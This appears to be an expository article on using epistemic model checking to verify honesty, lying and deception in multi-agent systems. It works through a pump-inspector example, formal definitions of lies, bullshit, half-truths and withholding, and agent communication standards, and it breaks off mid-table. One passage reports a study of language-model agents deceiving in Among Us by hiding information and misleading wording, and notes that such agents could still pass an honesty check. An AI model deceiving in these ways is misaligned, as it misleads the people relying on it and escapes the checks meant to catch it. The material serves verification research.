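# Checking multi-agent systems for lying, deception and honesty with epistemic model checking

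## Knowledge, belief and models of agents

Epistemic model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether a statement about what several agents know or believe is true in a formal model of those agents. An agent can be a person, a robot, a program or a component of a computer network. Typical statements are that an eavesdropper never learns a key, or that each party to a contract knows the other has signed. The method is relevant to honesty because honesty depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who repeats a false rumour is mistaken if they believe it and dishonest if they believe the opposite, even though the words and the facts are the same. Distinguishing these cases formally requires a model that gives "believes" an exact meaning and a procedure for working out who believes what.

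### What a model checker does

Model checking began in 1981 as a way to verify hardware designs and programs with many parts running at once, and did not yet deal with knowledge. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson proposed it in the United States and Joseph Sifakis, independently, in France. *Model Checking*, their joint Turing Award lecture (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), describes a tool with two inputs. One is a program or circuit, treated as a finite graph whose nodes are the states the system can be in and whose edges are its possible steps. The other is a formula that expresses a requirement, for instance that two processes never enter a critical section at the same time. The model checker searches the whole graph and returns either "true" or a counterexample, which is a run of the model in which the formula fails. Some engineers use model checkers only for the counterexamples, since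 a failing run shows where to look for the fault.

Testing, the more familiar method, runs the system itself on a selection of inputs, and however many tests the system passes, the next input may still break it. A model checker instead examines a model of the system and covers every state the model can reach, so when it returns "true", no case in the model is left unchecked. Clarke and colleagues ask that the model be faithful, meaning that any property verified on it also holds of the real system. They note that engineers can achieve this fairly easily for hardware but with much more trouble for software.

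Theorem proving describes the system by axioms and derives the requirement from them step by step, often by hand. In *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving*, Uribe calls this deductive verification, calls model checking algorithmic verification, and regards their strengths as complementary. A proof can cover a system with infinitely many states, for which no general model-checking procedure exists. But proofs take a lot of work to construct, and when an attempt fails, it may be unclear whether the requirement is false or the prover has not found the argument.

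### Possible worlds: the pump example

The example used throughout is a pump that is either sound or faulty. An inspector reads a gauge, which may be wrong, and then sends the owner the message "sound" or "faulty". The owner sees only the message. Let s stand for "the pump is sound", g for "the gauge reads sound" and m for "the message is 'sound'". Nothing so far requires the gauge to agree with the pump or the message to agree with the gauge, so all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of truth values can occur.

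| World | Pump (s) | Gauge (g) | Message (m) | Inspector considers possible | Owner considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | sound | sound | "sound" | w1, w5 | w1, w3, w5, w7 |
| w2 | sound | sound | "faulty" | w2, w6 | w2, w4, w6, w8 |
| w3 | sound | faulty | "sound" | w3, w7 | w1, w3, w5, w7 |
| w4 | sound | faulty | "faulty" | w4, w8 | w2, w4, w6, w8 |
| w5 | faulty | sound | "sound" | w1, w5 | w1, w3, w5, w7 |
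| w6 | faulty | sound | "faulty" | w2, w6 | w2, w4, w6, w8 |
| w7 | faulty | faulty | "sound" | w3, w7 | w1, w3, w5, w7 |
| w8 | faulty | faulty | "faulty" | w4, w8 | w2, w4, w6, w8 |

This table is a complete Kripke model. A Kripke model consists of a set of possible worlds, a valuation that fixes which basic propositions are true in each world, and, for each agent i, a relation R_i that links a world w to every world the agent considers possible when w is the actual one. The inspector's column follows from the reading and the message she sent, while the owner's follows from the message alone. Jamroga and Penczek point out in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* that such a model usually represents the system from the standpoint of an outside observer who sees everything, most often the system's designer.

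The standard textbook on the subject is by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), *Reasoning About Knowledge*, and its chapter *A Model for Knowledge* gives the rule that turns these relations into knowledge:

K_i φ is true at world w exactly when φ is true at every world v such that w R_i v.

Agent i knows φ if φ holds in every world that i considers possible. "Not", "and" and "if … then" have their usual logical meanings.

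Write I for the inspector and O for the owner, and take w1, where the pump is sound, the gauge reads sound and the message is "sound". Does the inspector know the reading? She cannot tell w1 from w5, and g is true in both, so K_I g is true at w1. Does she know that the pump is sound? At w1 it is, at w5 it is not, and one exception is enough: K_I s is false at w1. Every other row gives the same result, because the inspector's worlds pair off (w1 with w5, w2 with w6, w3 with w7, w4 with w8) and the members of a pair differ in the pump and in nothing else. So at all eight worlds

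(K_I g ∨ K_I ¬g) ∧ ¬K_I s ∧ ¬K_I ¬s.

The inspector always knows what the gauge reads and never knows whether the pump is sound.

The rows where the gauge is wrong, w3 to w6, cause this. If the gauge could not err, those rows would drop out, the inspector could tell the remaining worlds apart, and at w1 and w2 she would know that the pump is sound. A gauge that sometimes misses a fault but never raises a false alarm removes only w3 and w4. She then knows the pump is faulty when the gauge reads "faulty", but a "sound" reading still leaves w1 and w5 possible. The probability of an error does not matter, so a gauge that fails once in a million readings prevents her from knowing just as much as one that fails every other time. This is one reason to model belief as well.

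Formulas can also nest one agent's knowledge inside another's. At w1, K_I ¬K_O g is true, which means the inspector knows that the owner does not know the reading, since the owner cannot exclude w3, where the gauge reads "faulty". The inspector can exclude w3 because she sees that the gauge reads "sound", but the model must still include w3 because her knowledge of what the owner knows depends on it. *A Model for Knowledge* gives a similar example from a card game, in which a deal that one player has ruled out still affects what that player knows about the other.

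A program does this calculation using the basic procedure in the textbook's next chapter, *Completeness and Complexity*. It lists the parts of the formula from shortest to longest and marks the worlds where each part is true. For ¬K_I s the parts are s, K_I s and ¬K_I s. The program first marks s at w1 to w4. It then marks K_I s at every world whose links for the inspector all lead to worlds marked s. There are no such worlds, so it marks ¬K_I s everywhere. The running time is at most proportional to the size of the model (worlds plus links) times the length of the formula.

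### Knowledge and belief

In the pump model each agent's relation is an equivalence relation, so it divides the worlds into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a cell. The relation has this form whenever the agent's information alone determines what the agent considers possible, and K_i then obeys the logic S5. Belief, written B_i φ, has the same truth rule as knowledge, but its relation has to meet weaker conditions, and its usual logic is KD45. KD45 is named after its axioms, K, D, 4 and 5, while S5 is the traditional name for the system with axioms K, T, 4 and 5. The table states the axioms using K_i, which is replaced by B_i for belief.

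| Axiom | Formula | In words | Property of the relation | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ → ψ)) → K_i ψ | The agent knows whatever follows from what she knows | none needed | both |
| T | K_i φ → φ | What the agent knows is true | reflexive: the actual world is always among those considered possible | S5 only |
| D | ¬K_i false | The agent does not accept a contradiction | serial: the agent always considers at least one world possible | KD45 as an axiom; in S5 it follows from T |
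| 4 | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | If she knows something, she knows that she knows it | transitive | both |
| 5 | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | If she does not know something, she knows that she does not | Euclidean: any two worlds considered possible from w are possible from each other | both |

The logics of knowledge and belief differ only in axiom T, which says that whatever an agent knows is true. *Completeness and Complexity* gives the example of Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs. The son is drug-free in every world Fred considers possible. If the son does take drugs, the actual world is not among those worlds, and Fred's belief is false. It is therefore not knowledge, even if he claims it is.

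The inspector can be in Fred's position. Suppose she trusts the gauge, so that when it reads "sound" she disregards the worlds with a faulty pump. Her belief relation then leads from both w1 and w5 to w1 alone. At w5, B_I s is true although the pump is faulty, while K_I s remains false. Her knowledge follows from what she can see, but her beliefs also depend on the added assumption that she trusts the gauge.

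Philosophers have criticised S5 as an account of knowledge for decades, especially axiom 5, because people are often unaware of their own ignorance. *Completeness and Complexity* takes the view that there is no single true notion of knowledge and that the right one depends on the application. Whichever relation is chosen, though, axiom K holds and agents know every formula that is true throughout the model. This makes them perfect reasoners, an idealisation usually called logical omniscience. *A Model for Knowledge* acknowledges this problem when discussing a puzzle in which children deduce from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are muddy. It notes that a slow child might have all the information required and still not work out the answer. The idealisation is harmless for an inspector with one gauge, but less so for an agent whose "knowledge" would include the solution to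 a hard computation.

### Interpreted systems and time

One can write out the relations for eight worlds by hand, but for a working system they are usually derived from an interpreted system. Each agent has a local state, which holds the information available to it at that moment, and the environment has its own state. Together, these make up a global state. Each agent also has a list of actions, a protocol that fixes which actions it may take in which local state, and a rule for how its local state changes. These rules determine which global states the system can reach from its initial ones. In a given global state, an agent knows whatever is true in every reachable global state where its local state is the same.

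In *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, Raimondi sees it as an advantage that the knowledge relations follow from how the system runs, so nobody has to stipulate what a process knows. The modeller does have to decide what goes into a local state, and this choice affects what an agent knows. For example, if the inspector's local state has no place for last week's reading, the modelled inspector has forgotten it.

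In the pump example, the environment's state is the condition of the pump. The inspector's local state is the gauge reading and any message she has sent, and the owner's is any message he has received. There are four initial states, since the pump and the reading can each be sound or faulty. In all four, no message has been sent and m is false. The inspector's protocol allows her to send either message, and one step later the system is in one of the eight worlds of the table, where it stays. The system therefore has twelve reachable states.

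Temporal operators describe how a system changes from step to step. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, combine K_i with the operators of the logic CTL, in which A stands for "along all futures", E for "along some future", G for "always" and F for "at some point". AG φ is true when φ holds in every reachable state, and EF φ is true when φ holds in some reachable state. EF φ is equivalent to ¬AG ¬φ, so either operator can be defined using the other.

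In the pump model AG(¬K_I s ∧ ¬K_I ¬s) is true, because the four initial states pair off for the inspector just as the later ones do. EF m is true from every initial state, since she may send "sound" whatever she has read. A more interesting requirement is

AG(m → K_O g),

that is, whenever the owner receives "sound", he knows that the gauge read sound. This is false, and a model checker could return the following counterexample: the pump is sound, the gauge reads "faulty", the inspector sends "sound", and the system ends up in w3.

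If the inspector's protocol instead requires her always to pass on the reading, worlds w2, w3, w6 and w7 become unreachable. An owner who receives "sound" is left with w1 and w5. The gauge reads sound in both, so the formula is true, but he still does not know that the pump is sound, since w5 remains possible. The owner sees exactly what he saw before, but he knows more because K_O ranges over the states the whole system can reach, and there are now fewer of them. What an agent can learn from a message therefore depends on what the sender's protocol allows her to send, so a modeller who builds an obedient inspector into the protocol also decides how much the owner knows.

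### From Hintikka to the first tools

Fagin and colleagues trace the formal study of knowledge to Georg Henrik von Wright's work in the early 1950s and to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the first book on epistemic logic. Later philosophers argued mainly about which axioms knowledge should obey, and mostly considered a single knower. Their notation, with operators such as K and B, is still in use, and modal logics remain the most widespread kind of epistemic logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019).

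Computer scientists took up epistemic logic in the 1980s to reason about distributed systems, in which separate processors coordinate by exchanging messages, and the knowledge of groups became its main subject. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, first presented in 1984, Halpern and Moses treated communication as a change in the system's state of knowledge. They also proved that practical systems cannot attain common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Interpreted systems date from the same period. Lomuscio and Penczek credit three groups with developing them independently (Parikh and Ramanujam; Halpern and Moses; and Rosenschein) and the textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi with making them popular.

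Researchers at first relied on proof to verify systems. They described a system by a set of formulas and tried to derive the requirement from them. This means checking whether a formula is valid, or true at every world of every model of a given kind, which is much harder than checking whether it is true in one model. The simplest decision procedure in *Completeness and Complexity* constructs every model with 2^n worlds, where n is the length of the formula, and looks for one in which the formula fails. Halpern and Vardi (1991) argued for model checking instead in *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto*, which Lomuscio and Penczek cite for the shift of attention from theorem proving to model checking. Clarke and colleagues recall that model checking at first confused people, who were used to asking whether a formula is true in some model or in all of them, and that hardly anyone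 thought truth in one given model was an interesting problem.

Model checking was extended to knowledge most of a decade later. Lomuscio and Penczek date the first contribution to the very end of the 1990s, when Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov analysed how hard the check becomes if agents remember everything they have observed. Programs followed within a few years. MCK was the first available model checker for knowledge and time combined, and MCMAS, by Raimondi's account, was first released in 2004. Both were often tested on David Chaum's problem of the dining cryptographers, in which three diners find out whether one of them has paid the bill, without the other two learning which one it was. By 2007 the technique could handle eight or more diners, in models with about 10^36 states.

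## Writing lying, deception and honesty as formulas

A formula for honesty needs an assertion operator as well as B_i. The formula say_i φ means "agent i asserts φ". In the pump model, say_I s becomes true when the inspector sends "sound", and say_I ¬s becomes true when she sends "faulty". Both are false in the four initial states.

| Notion | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | AG(say_i φ → B_i φ) | In every reachable state, i believes whatever i asserts |
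| Truthfulness | AG(say_i φ → φ) | In every reachable state, whatever i asserts is true |
| Lying | say_i φ ∧ B_i ¬φ | i asserts something that i believes to be false |

Since φ stands for any claim, a checker needs one copy of the formula for each message. The inspector is honest if AG(say_I s → B_I s) and AG(say_I ¬s → B_I ¬s) are both true. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, report an earlier version of this rule from Liau, who calls an agent honest if it believes everything it utters. AG applies the rule to every state, so if say_i φ stays true after the message is sent, an agent that speaks honestly and later stops believing φ will fail the check. The pump model avoids this because the inspector's beliefs never change once she has sent her message. Where beliefs can change, say_i φ should be true only at the moment of sending.

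### The eight pump cases

If the inspector trusts her gauge, she believes that the pump is in whatever condition the gauge shows, and the eight worlds fall into four pairs.

| World | Pump | Inspector believes | Message | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | sound | sound | "sound" | honest and true |
| w8 | faulty | faulty | "faulty" | honest and true |
| w4 | sound | faulty | "faulty" | honest but false |
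| w5 | faulty | sound | "sound" | honest but false |
| w3 | sound | faulty | "sound" | a lie that happens to be true |
| w6 | faulty | sound | "faulty" | a lie that happens to be true |
| w2 | sound | sound | "faulty" | a lie that is false |
| w7 | faulty | faulty | "sound" | a lie that is false |

Making her report the gauge reading as part of the protocol removes exactly the four worlds in which she lies. The honesty formula is then true, but the truthfulness formula is still false, with w4 and w5 as counterexamples, because the gauge can give her a wrong reading.

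No protocol can make this inspector truthful if it lets her send any messages at all. Her local state is the same whether a "sound" reading comes from a sound pump or a faulty one, so any message she may send in one case she may also send in the other, and in one of them it is false. More generally, suppose an agent's local state records what the agent asserts. Then if say_i φ is true in some state, it is also true in every state that i cannot tell from it. If the agent is truthful, φ is true in all of those states too, which is what K_i φ means. So AG(say_i φ → φ) is true exactly when AG(say_i φ → K_i φ) is true. An agent can therefore guarantee truthfulness only about things it knows, whereas to be honest it only has to check what it says against its own beliefs.

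In worlds w3 and w6, someone is lying to the owner even though the information he receives is correct. Augustine defended this classification around AD 395 in *On Lying*, which the Tertullian Project publishes in English. He argued that a person who says something false but believes it is in error and perhaps rash, but does not lie, while a person who says something true but thinks it false does lie, because one judges the speaker "from the sense of his own mind". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with a story by Sartre, in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes the man is somewhere else, but the guards find the comrade in the cemetery and arrest him.

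A record of a single inspection that ended in w3 would show only a correct message. Checking the whole model for truthfulness also covers w7, where the inspector has the same reading and sends the same message but is wrong.

Some communication standards rule out lies by definition. In FIPA-ACL, a standard language for messages between software agents, an agent may send "inform" only if it believes the content. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) points out that every well-formed assertion in such a language is therefore sincere, and that modelling lies requires relaxing this sincerity condition. It also notes that outsiders cannot verify the condition, because it concerns a private mental state. If a modeller copies the condition into the protocol, the honesty check will succeed whatever the real agents do, so the model must allow agents to send messages they do not believe.

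### Does a lie need an intention to deceive?

The lying formula in the first table has two parts, an assertion and a contrary belief. Many philosophers also require the speaker to intend to be believed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no definition of lying is universally accepted, but the most widely accepted one requires a person to make a statement to someone else, believe it false, and intend the other person to believe it true.

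Defenders of the intention condition can point to jokes, novels, acting and polite formulas, such as a servant telling an unwelcome visitor that Madam is not at home when both understand that she does not want to see him. Their opponents describe a witness at the trial of a violent criminal who gives false testimony because he fears for his life. He does not want anyone to believe him, yet he seems to be lying. In an example from Krstić (2021), Pinocchio tells the police that the murderer hiding in his house is not there, and counts on his growing nose to let them know that he is. Krstić concludes that some lies of this kind are genuine lies without any intention to deceive. Many who drop the intention condition replace it with another, for example that the speaker must assert the statement or vouch for its truth, which would exclude the novelist and the actor.

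Augustine already saw that whether someone has lied can depend on the definition of lying. He imagines two speakers who each know that robbers are waiting on a road and that the listener distrusts what they say. The first wants to protect the listener and says that there are no robbers, expecting him to conclude the opposite and stay away. The second wants to harm him and says truthfully that there are robbers, expecting him to disbelieve it and go. If lying means willingly saying something false, only the first has lied. If it means saying anything with the will to deceive, only the second has. If it requires both the falsehood and the will to deceive, neither has. Augustine leaves the matter open, saying only that a falsehood told in order to deceive is certainly a lie.

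The dispute matters less for model checking, because the two-part formula say_i φ ∧ B_i ¬φ is true wherever the three-part definition applies. A model in which the two-part formula is never true therefore contains no lies on either view. The formula will raise some false alarms, in cases such as jokes and agreed codes, but these should be rare among programs whose messages have fixed meanings. Logicians who accept the intention condition may still leave it out of their models. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues follow Augustine in treating the intention to mislead as part of lying, but they leave that intention out of their formal system to keep it simple.

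### The definitions of Sakama, Caminada and Herzig

Other kinds of dishonesty are harder to define without intention. Sakama and colleagues' logic adds two operators to B_i. Int_i φ (which they write with I) means that agent i intends φ, and say_ij φ (which they write with C) means that i communicates φ to j. Their definitions in this notation are as follows.

| Notion | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
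| Sincere communication | say_ij σ ∧ B_i σ | i tells j something i believes |
| Lie | say_ij σ ∧ B_i ¬σ ∧ Int_i B_j σ | i tells j something i believes false, meaning j to believe it |
| Lie about truthfulness | say_ij σ ∧ B_i ¬σ ∧ Int_i B_j B_i σ | the same, but meaning j to believe that i believes it |
| Bullshit | say_ij σ ∧ ¬B_i σ ∧ ¬B_i ¬σ | i tells j something on which i has no belief either way |
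| Withholding information | ¬say_ij σ ∧ B_i σ ∧ Int_i ¬B_j σ | i keeps back something i believes, meaning j not to believe it |
| Half-truth σ, suggesting δ | say_ij σ ∧ B_i σ ∧ Int_i B_j σ ∧ ¬B_i B_j δ ∧ B_i B_j(σ → δ) ∧ B_i ¬δ ∧ ¬say_ij ¬δ ∧ Int_i B_j δ | i tells j something i believes, expecting and meaning j to infer something i believes false |
| Attempted deception | lie ∨ (bullshit ∧ Int_i B_j σ) ∨ withholding ∨ half-truth | i acts, or keeps quiet, in order to mislead j |
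| Successful deception by lying | lie ⇒ B_j σ | j believes σ as a consequence of i's lie |

In the lie about truthfulness, a crime boss knows that one of his men is an informant and tells that man there are no informants in the organisation. The informant knows this is false, but the boss wants him to think that the boss believes it.

Intention and communication each have their own relation between worlds and follow the same truth rule as belief. If the model includes these relations, the marking procedure for K_i and B_i therefore handles every row except the last. Intention is difficult to model because a protocol lists an agent's possible actions but not what the agent wants to achieve by them. The modeller has to stipulate the intentions or define them causally, by how the agent's choices depend on their effects.

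Sakama and colleagues prove several properties from the axioms, including that every statement a speaker makes in order to be believed is intentionally sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit, and never more than one of these. This follows because the speaker believes σ, believes ¬σ or believes neither, and axiom D prevents her from believing both.

Other results show that a lie combined with a sincere statement is still a lie, and that bullshit statements can combine into a lie. A job applicant who claims to be skilled in typing and technical writing, but has only the first skill, lies about the pair without lying about the typing. For bullshit, suppose an inspector believes that at least one of two pumps is broken but has no idea which. If she tells the owner that the first works and that the second works, each claim on its own is bullshit. But she believes the two claims are not both true,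 so if she intends the owner to believe both, the combination is a lie, which a checker that examines messages one at a time would miss.

Lying that σ also counts as withholding ¬σ, and telling a half-truth that suggests δ counts as withholding ¬δ. So withholding is the broadest of the four categories, although an agent cannot both lie that σ and withhold σ.

Some of the theorems hold only because the agents are idealised. Anyone who lies believes that she is lying, since the axioms give every agent full awareness of her own beliefs, intentions and communications. For a similar reason, nobody can bullshit about her own beliefs. Nobody can lie about a logical truth or a contradiction either, because the agents are perfect reasoners and the communication axiom prevents them from asserting a contradiction. In a model where arithmetic holds in every world, a dishonest accountant could not give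 a false total. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that they inherit logical omniscience from possible-worlds models. To represent a lie about a calculation, the modeller has to include worlds in which the calculation comes out differently.

### The inspector who never reads the gauge

If the inspector instead sends a message without looking at the gauge, her local state contains only the message. After sending "sound" she considers w1, w3, w5 and w7 possible, and after sending "faulty" she considers the other four possible. Each group includes worlds where the pump is sound and worlds where it is faulty. If she has no other opinion about the pump, she believes neither s nor ¬s in any of the eight worlds, so whatever she sends is bullshit, even though it is true in four of them.

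The honesty formula fails in all eight worlds, as it should, but the agent satisfies AG ¬(say_i φ ∧ B_i ¬φ), which only forbids lying. A check meant to exclude agents that make things up should therefore test for honesty, not just for the absence of lies. Some philosophers would call making things up lying too, since they count it as lying to assert without qualification something one does not believe to be true.

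The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who saw indifference to the truth as the essence of bullshit. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* adds an explanation based on incentives. A financial adviser on commission has reason to push particular products, by lying or, more probably, by telling misleading truths. An adviser who charges by the hour has no stake in which product the client buys, but still has to appear knowledgeable, and real expertise is expensive to acquire. The hourly adviser can therefore recommend any product, as long as the recommendation sounds well informed.

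Caminada writes his formulas with knowledge where the table has belief, but belief is the better operator for a fallible observer. In his version, a lie is an utterance of p by someone who knows ¬p, and bullshit is an utterance of p by someone who knows neither p nor ¬p. In the pump model, even the inspector who reads the gauge never knows the condition of the pump. By these formulas she therefore cannot lie about it, and every message she sends is bullshit, including the honest and true ones in w1 and w8. The knowledge version also makes every lie false, which contradicts Augustine. Caminada considers the strict notion of knowledge too demanding for many practical purposes and proposes a weaker one, on which an agent knows p if it can defend an argument for p against criticism.

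### Misleading by true statements and by silence

An agent can pass the honesty check and still try to mislead. Suppose the inspector has noticed that the gauge is stuck on "sound", and believes that the pump is faulty. She tells the owner, "The gauge reads sound." She believes this, so say_I g → B_I g is true. If she expects and intends him to infer that the pump is sound, her statement is a half-truth with σ = g and δ = s.

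The trick depends on the owner's assumptions. If he drew only the conclusions that follow from what he hears, a true statement could leave him ignorant but not mistaken. Caminada gives the example of Tweety. Most people who are told only that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, so a speaker can mislead them by not mentioning that Tweety is a penguin. In the half-truth formula, the conjunct B_i B_j(σ → δ) expresses the speaker's belief that the hearer makes such an assumption. If the owner in a model makes no such default assumptions, the model will contain no successful half-truths, even if the inspector tries to mislead him.

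Augustine's second speaker, who tells the truth about the robbers in order to be disbelieved, also passes the honesty check. He is not telling a half-truth as the table defines it, because a half-truth requires the speaker to want the true statement believed.

Silence is easier still. If the protocol allows the inspector to send nothing, and she never does, say_I s and say_I ¬s are false everywhere and the honesty formula is true for want of anything to test. One cannot repair this by forbidding withholding in general. Without the intention condition, the withholding formula reduces to ¬say_ij σ ∧ B_i σ, which is true of nearly everything an agent believes at any given moment. A more workable approach is to state a duty of disclosure for particular facts, such as

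AG(B_I ¬s → AF say_I ¬s),

where AF means "on every future, at some point". Whenever the inspector believes that the pump is faulty, she must eventually say so. The modeller has to decide which facts deserve such a formula. Sakama and colleagues cite the view that withholding information is wrong where there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it, and note that their logic has no means of expressing any of these.

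How much these gaps matter depends on the purpose of the check. Sakama and colleagues rank half-truths as the mildest of their four categories and lies as the worst, because a half-truth at least communicates something the speaker believes. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing the game Among Us, counts hiding information and using wording that invites a wrong belief as deception, just as it counts false claims. An agent could often hide information or mislead through wording and still satisfy AG(say_i φ → B_i φ).

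### From a false belief to deception

Since honesty does not protect the owner, one might look at his beliefs instead and check whether he ever believes something false about the pump:

(B_O s ∧ ¬s) ∨ (B_O ¬s ∧ s).

If the owner trusts both the inspector and the gauge, he considers only w1 possible after "sound" and only w8 possible after "faulty". The formula is then true in w2, w4, w5 and w7. But nobody deceived him in w4 and w5, where the inspector was honest and the gauge was wrong. The formula is false in w3 and w6, even though the inspector lied, because the owner ends up with a true belief about the pump.

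The formula also does not specify what caused the false belief. If the owner already believed that the pump was sound, perhaps because of the seller's brochure, B_O s ∧ ¬s can be true in an initial state, before the inspector has sent anything. Adding the inspector's beliefs and intentions does not solve this. O'Neill defines deception as Int_i B_j σ ∧ B_i ¬σ ∧ B_j σ, which means that i intends j to believe something i believes is false, and j does believe it. Sakama and colleagues object that i might have done nothing to cause j's belief.

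In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) tested published formulas against conditions taken from the philosophical literature. For deception, these include an intention to deceive, evidence supplied by the deceiver, and success in producing the intended belief. None of the deception formulas in the review met every condition, but O'Neill's met all except the evidence condition.

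The arrow ⇒ in the last row of the table is meant to express the missing link. Sakama and colleagues read p ⇒ q as "q is a consequence of p", which requires p and q to both be true. To evaluate it, a model must specify which alternative worlds to examine, and they only sketch how this would work. They allow that a lie can deceive by sustaining an existing belief, so the check must consider what the owner would have believed if the inspector had sent something else. Comparing his beliefs before and after the message is not enough. In the pump model, his alternative belief is easy to determine because the trusting owner believes whatever she sends.

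Their formula still has a gap because it does not require σ to be false. In w3, the inspector lies by saying the pump is sound, the owner believes her, and the pump is in fact sound. This satisfies the formula for deception, although they define deception as causing a false belief. Adding ¬σ as a condition excludes this case.

But the owner in w3 is mistaken about something, namely the inspector. He thinks that she believes the pump is sound. Augustine noticed this as well: a liar whose statement turns out to be true still deceives the listener about what the liar thinks. The corresponding formula is

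(B_O B_I s ∧ ¬B_I s) ∨ (B_O B_I ¬s ∧ ¬B_I ¬s),

and for an owner who trusts the inspector and the gauge it is true in w2, w3, w6 and w7, the four lies, and in no other world.

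## Deciding what counts as an agent's belief

The honesty formula AG(say_i φ → B_i φ) needs a belief relation. The pump example defined one by assuming that the inspector trusts her gauge and so believes what it shows. A real program consists of instructions and stored values, and the programmer may not have labelled any of them as beliefs. Checking such a program for honesty requires first deciding in which states it counts as believing that the pump is sound.

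### The conformance problem

Engineers faced this question in the 1990s, when they tried to standardise the messages that agents built by different companies send one another. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, describes it as a conformance problem, in which a tester must decide whether a program always respects the meanings that a communication language assigns to its messages. Checking that messages are well formed is trivial, but if the language allows "inform φ" only when the sender believes φ, the tester has to find out what the program believes.

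The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, made this rule part of its standard. According to FIPA (2002), agent i may send j the message "inform φ" only if

B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ).

The sincerity condition is B_i φ. Bif_j φ means that j believes φ or believes ¬φ, and Uif_j φ means that j is undecided but leans one way. The rest of the formula therefore prevents i from informing j about φ when i believes that j already has a view on it. Separate messages, "confirm" and "disconfirm", are for listeners who are unsure or mistaken, and these also require sincerity.

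Agents do not have to use "inform", but any that do, including go-betweens, must follow its definition. If the inspector asks a dispatcher to inform the owner that the pump is sound, the dispatcher must believe it too. A dispatcher with no opinion may only tell the owner that the inspector intends to inform him that it is sound. The standard also entitles anyone who observes a message to believe that the sender met its lasting preconditions. An owner who reasons this way believes B_I s after every "sound", so he never suspects a lie.

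FIPA gives B_i the logic KD45, but no rule for finding the worlds that a particular program considers possible. Its annex allows an agent's goals and intentions to be explicit data structures or to remain implicit in the call stack of a simple Java program. This makes the standard easy to adopt, but a tester may have no data structure to inspect. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of an old program wrapped in an agent so that it can exchange speech-act messages. Nobody can prove that this agent is sincere, because there is no definition of when the old program believes something.

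Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, treated conformance as a decision problem, in which an algorithm must determine from the program text whether a message's condition is satisfied. The problem is undecidable for FIPA's language of the time, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. He also built two frameworks in which it is decidable, one using propositional logic and the other an epistemic logic that defines knowledge by program states. The problem is co-NP-complete in both, so no known algorithm is fast on every input.

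Undecidability is the smaller of the two obstacles, since a designer can avoid it by restricting the content of messages. The missing definition is a problem even for a single proposition such as s.

### Wooldridge's language and its use of knowledge

Wooldridge's 1999 language keeps the message "inform" but requires knowledge where FIPA requires belief:

do_i(inform_ij φ) → K_i φ.

An agent i must know φ whenever it informs j that φ. A program's local state consists of the point it has reached in its instructions and the current values of its variables. The program knows whatever is true in all the global states that share its local state, so the knowledge operator K_i has a definite meaning for any program, whether or not anyone thinks it has a mind. The language has three other messages with similar conditions. An agent may ask whether φ only if it does not know the answer, and may promise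 to do something or to refrain from it only if it knows that it will keep the promise.

Wooldridge's example is a program that starts with x = 5. It promises not to announce "x > 6" until x is 7, adds 1 to x until x exceeds 6, and then makes the announcement. This program conforms, because it reaches the announcement only when x is 7 and a program always knows the values of its own variables. Wooldridge relies on proof here, not model checking. The method is to describe the program's behaviour in formulas and derive the conditions on its messages from them, which he calls straightforward but somewhat lengthy.

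The program makes announcements only about its own variables, whereas the inspector makes claims about a pump that she cannot see into. Replacing belief with knowledge has a large effect on claims like hers. As the previous section showed, an agent whose local state records what it asserts satisfies AG(say_i φ → K_i φ) exactly when it satisfies AG(say_i φ → φ). Wooldridge's condition on "inform" therefore requires that what the agent says is true, and it no longer separates a lie from a mistake.

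In Wooldridge's formal models, K_i compares moments only within a single run. This makes no difference in his example, which has only one possible run. In the pump model, however, the run that ends in w1 contains no moment with a faulty pump, so applying this definition unchanged would wrongly credit the inspector with knowing that the pump is sound. To prevent this, K_i has to compare moments across all runs of the system, as it does in an interpreted system.

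### Public commitments in place of beliefs

Another response is to leave mental states out of the rules. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects that communication is public while beliefs are private, and that outsiders cannot inspect other companies' agents. He adds that even if someone knew an agent's complete design, current theories of belief would not uniquely determine what it believes. Many public acts take effect whatever the person believes or intends. Raising a hand at an auction makes a bid, and pressing "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge.

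Singh treats each message as creating commitments, written C(x, y, p) for "x is committed to y that p". Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he distinguishes three claims that a speaker makes. For an inspector who sends "sound", these claims apply as follows in the four worlds where she sends it (w1, w3, w5 and w7).

| Claim | Commitment | Worlds in which the claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
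| Objective: the content is true | C(I, O, s) | w1, w3 |
| Subjective: the speaker is sincere | C(I, O, B_I s) | w1, w5 |
| Practical: the speaker has reason to know | C(I, G, inform ⇝ s) | none |

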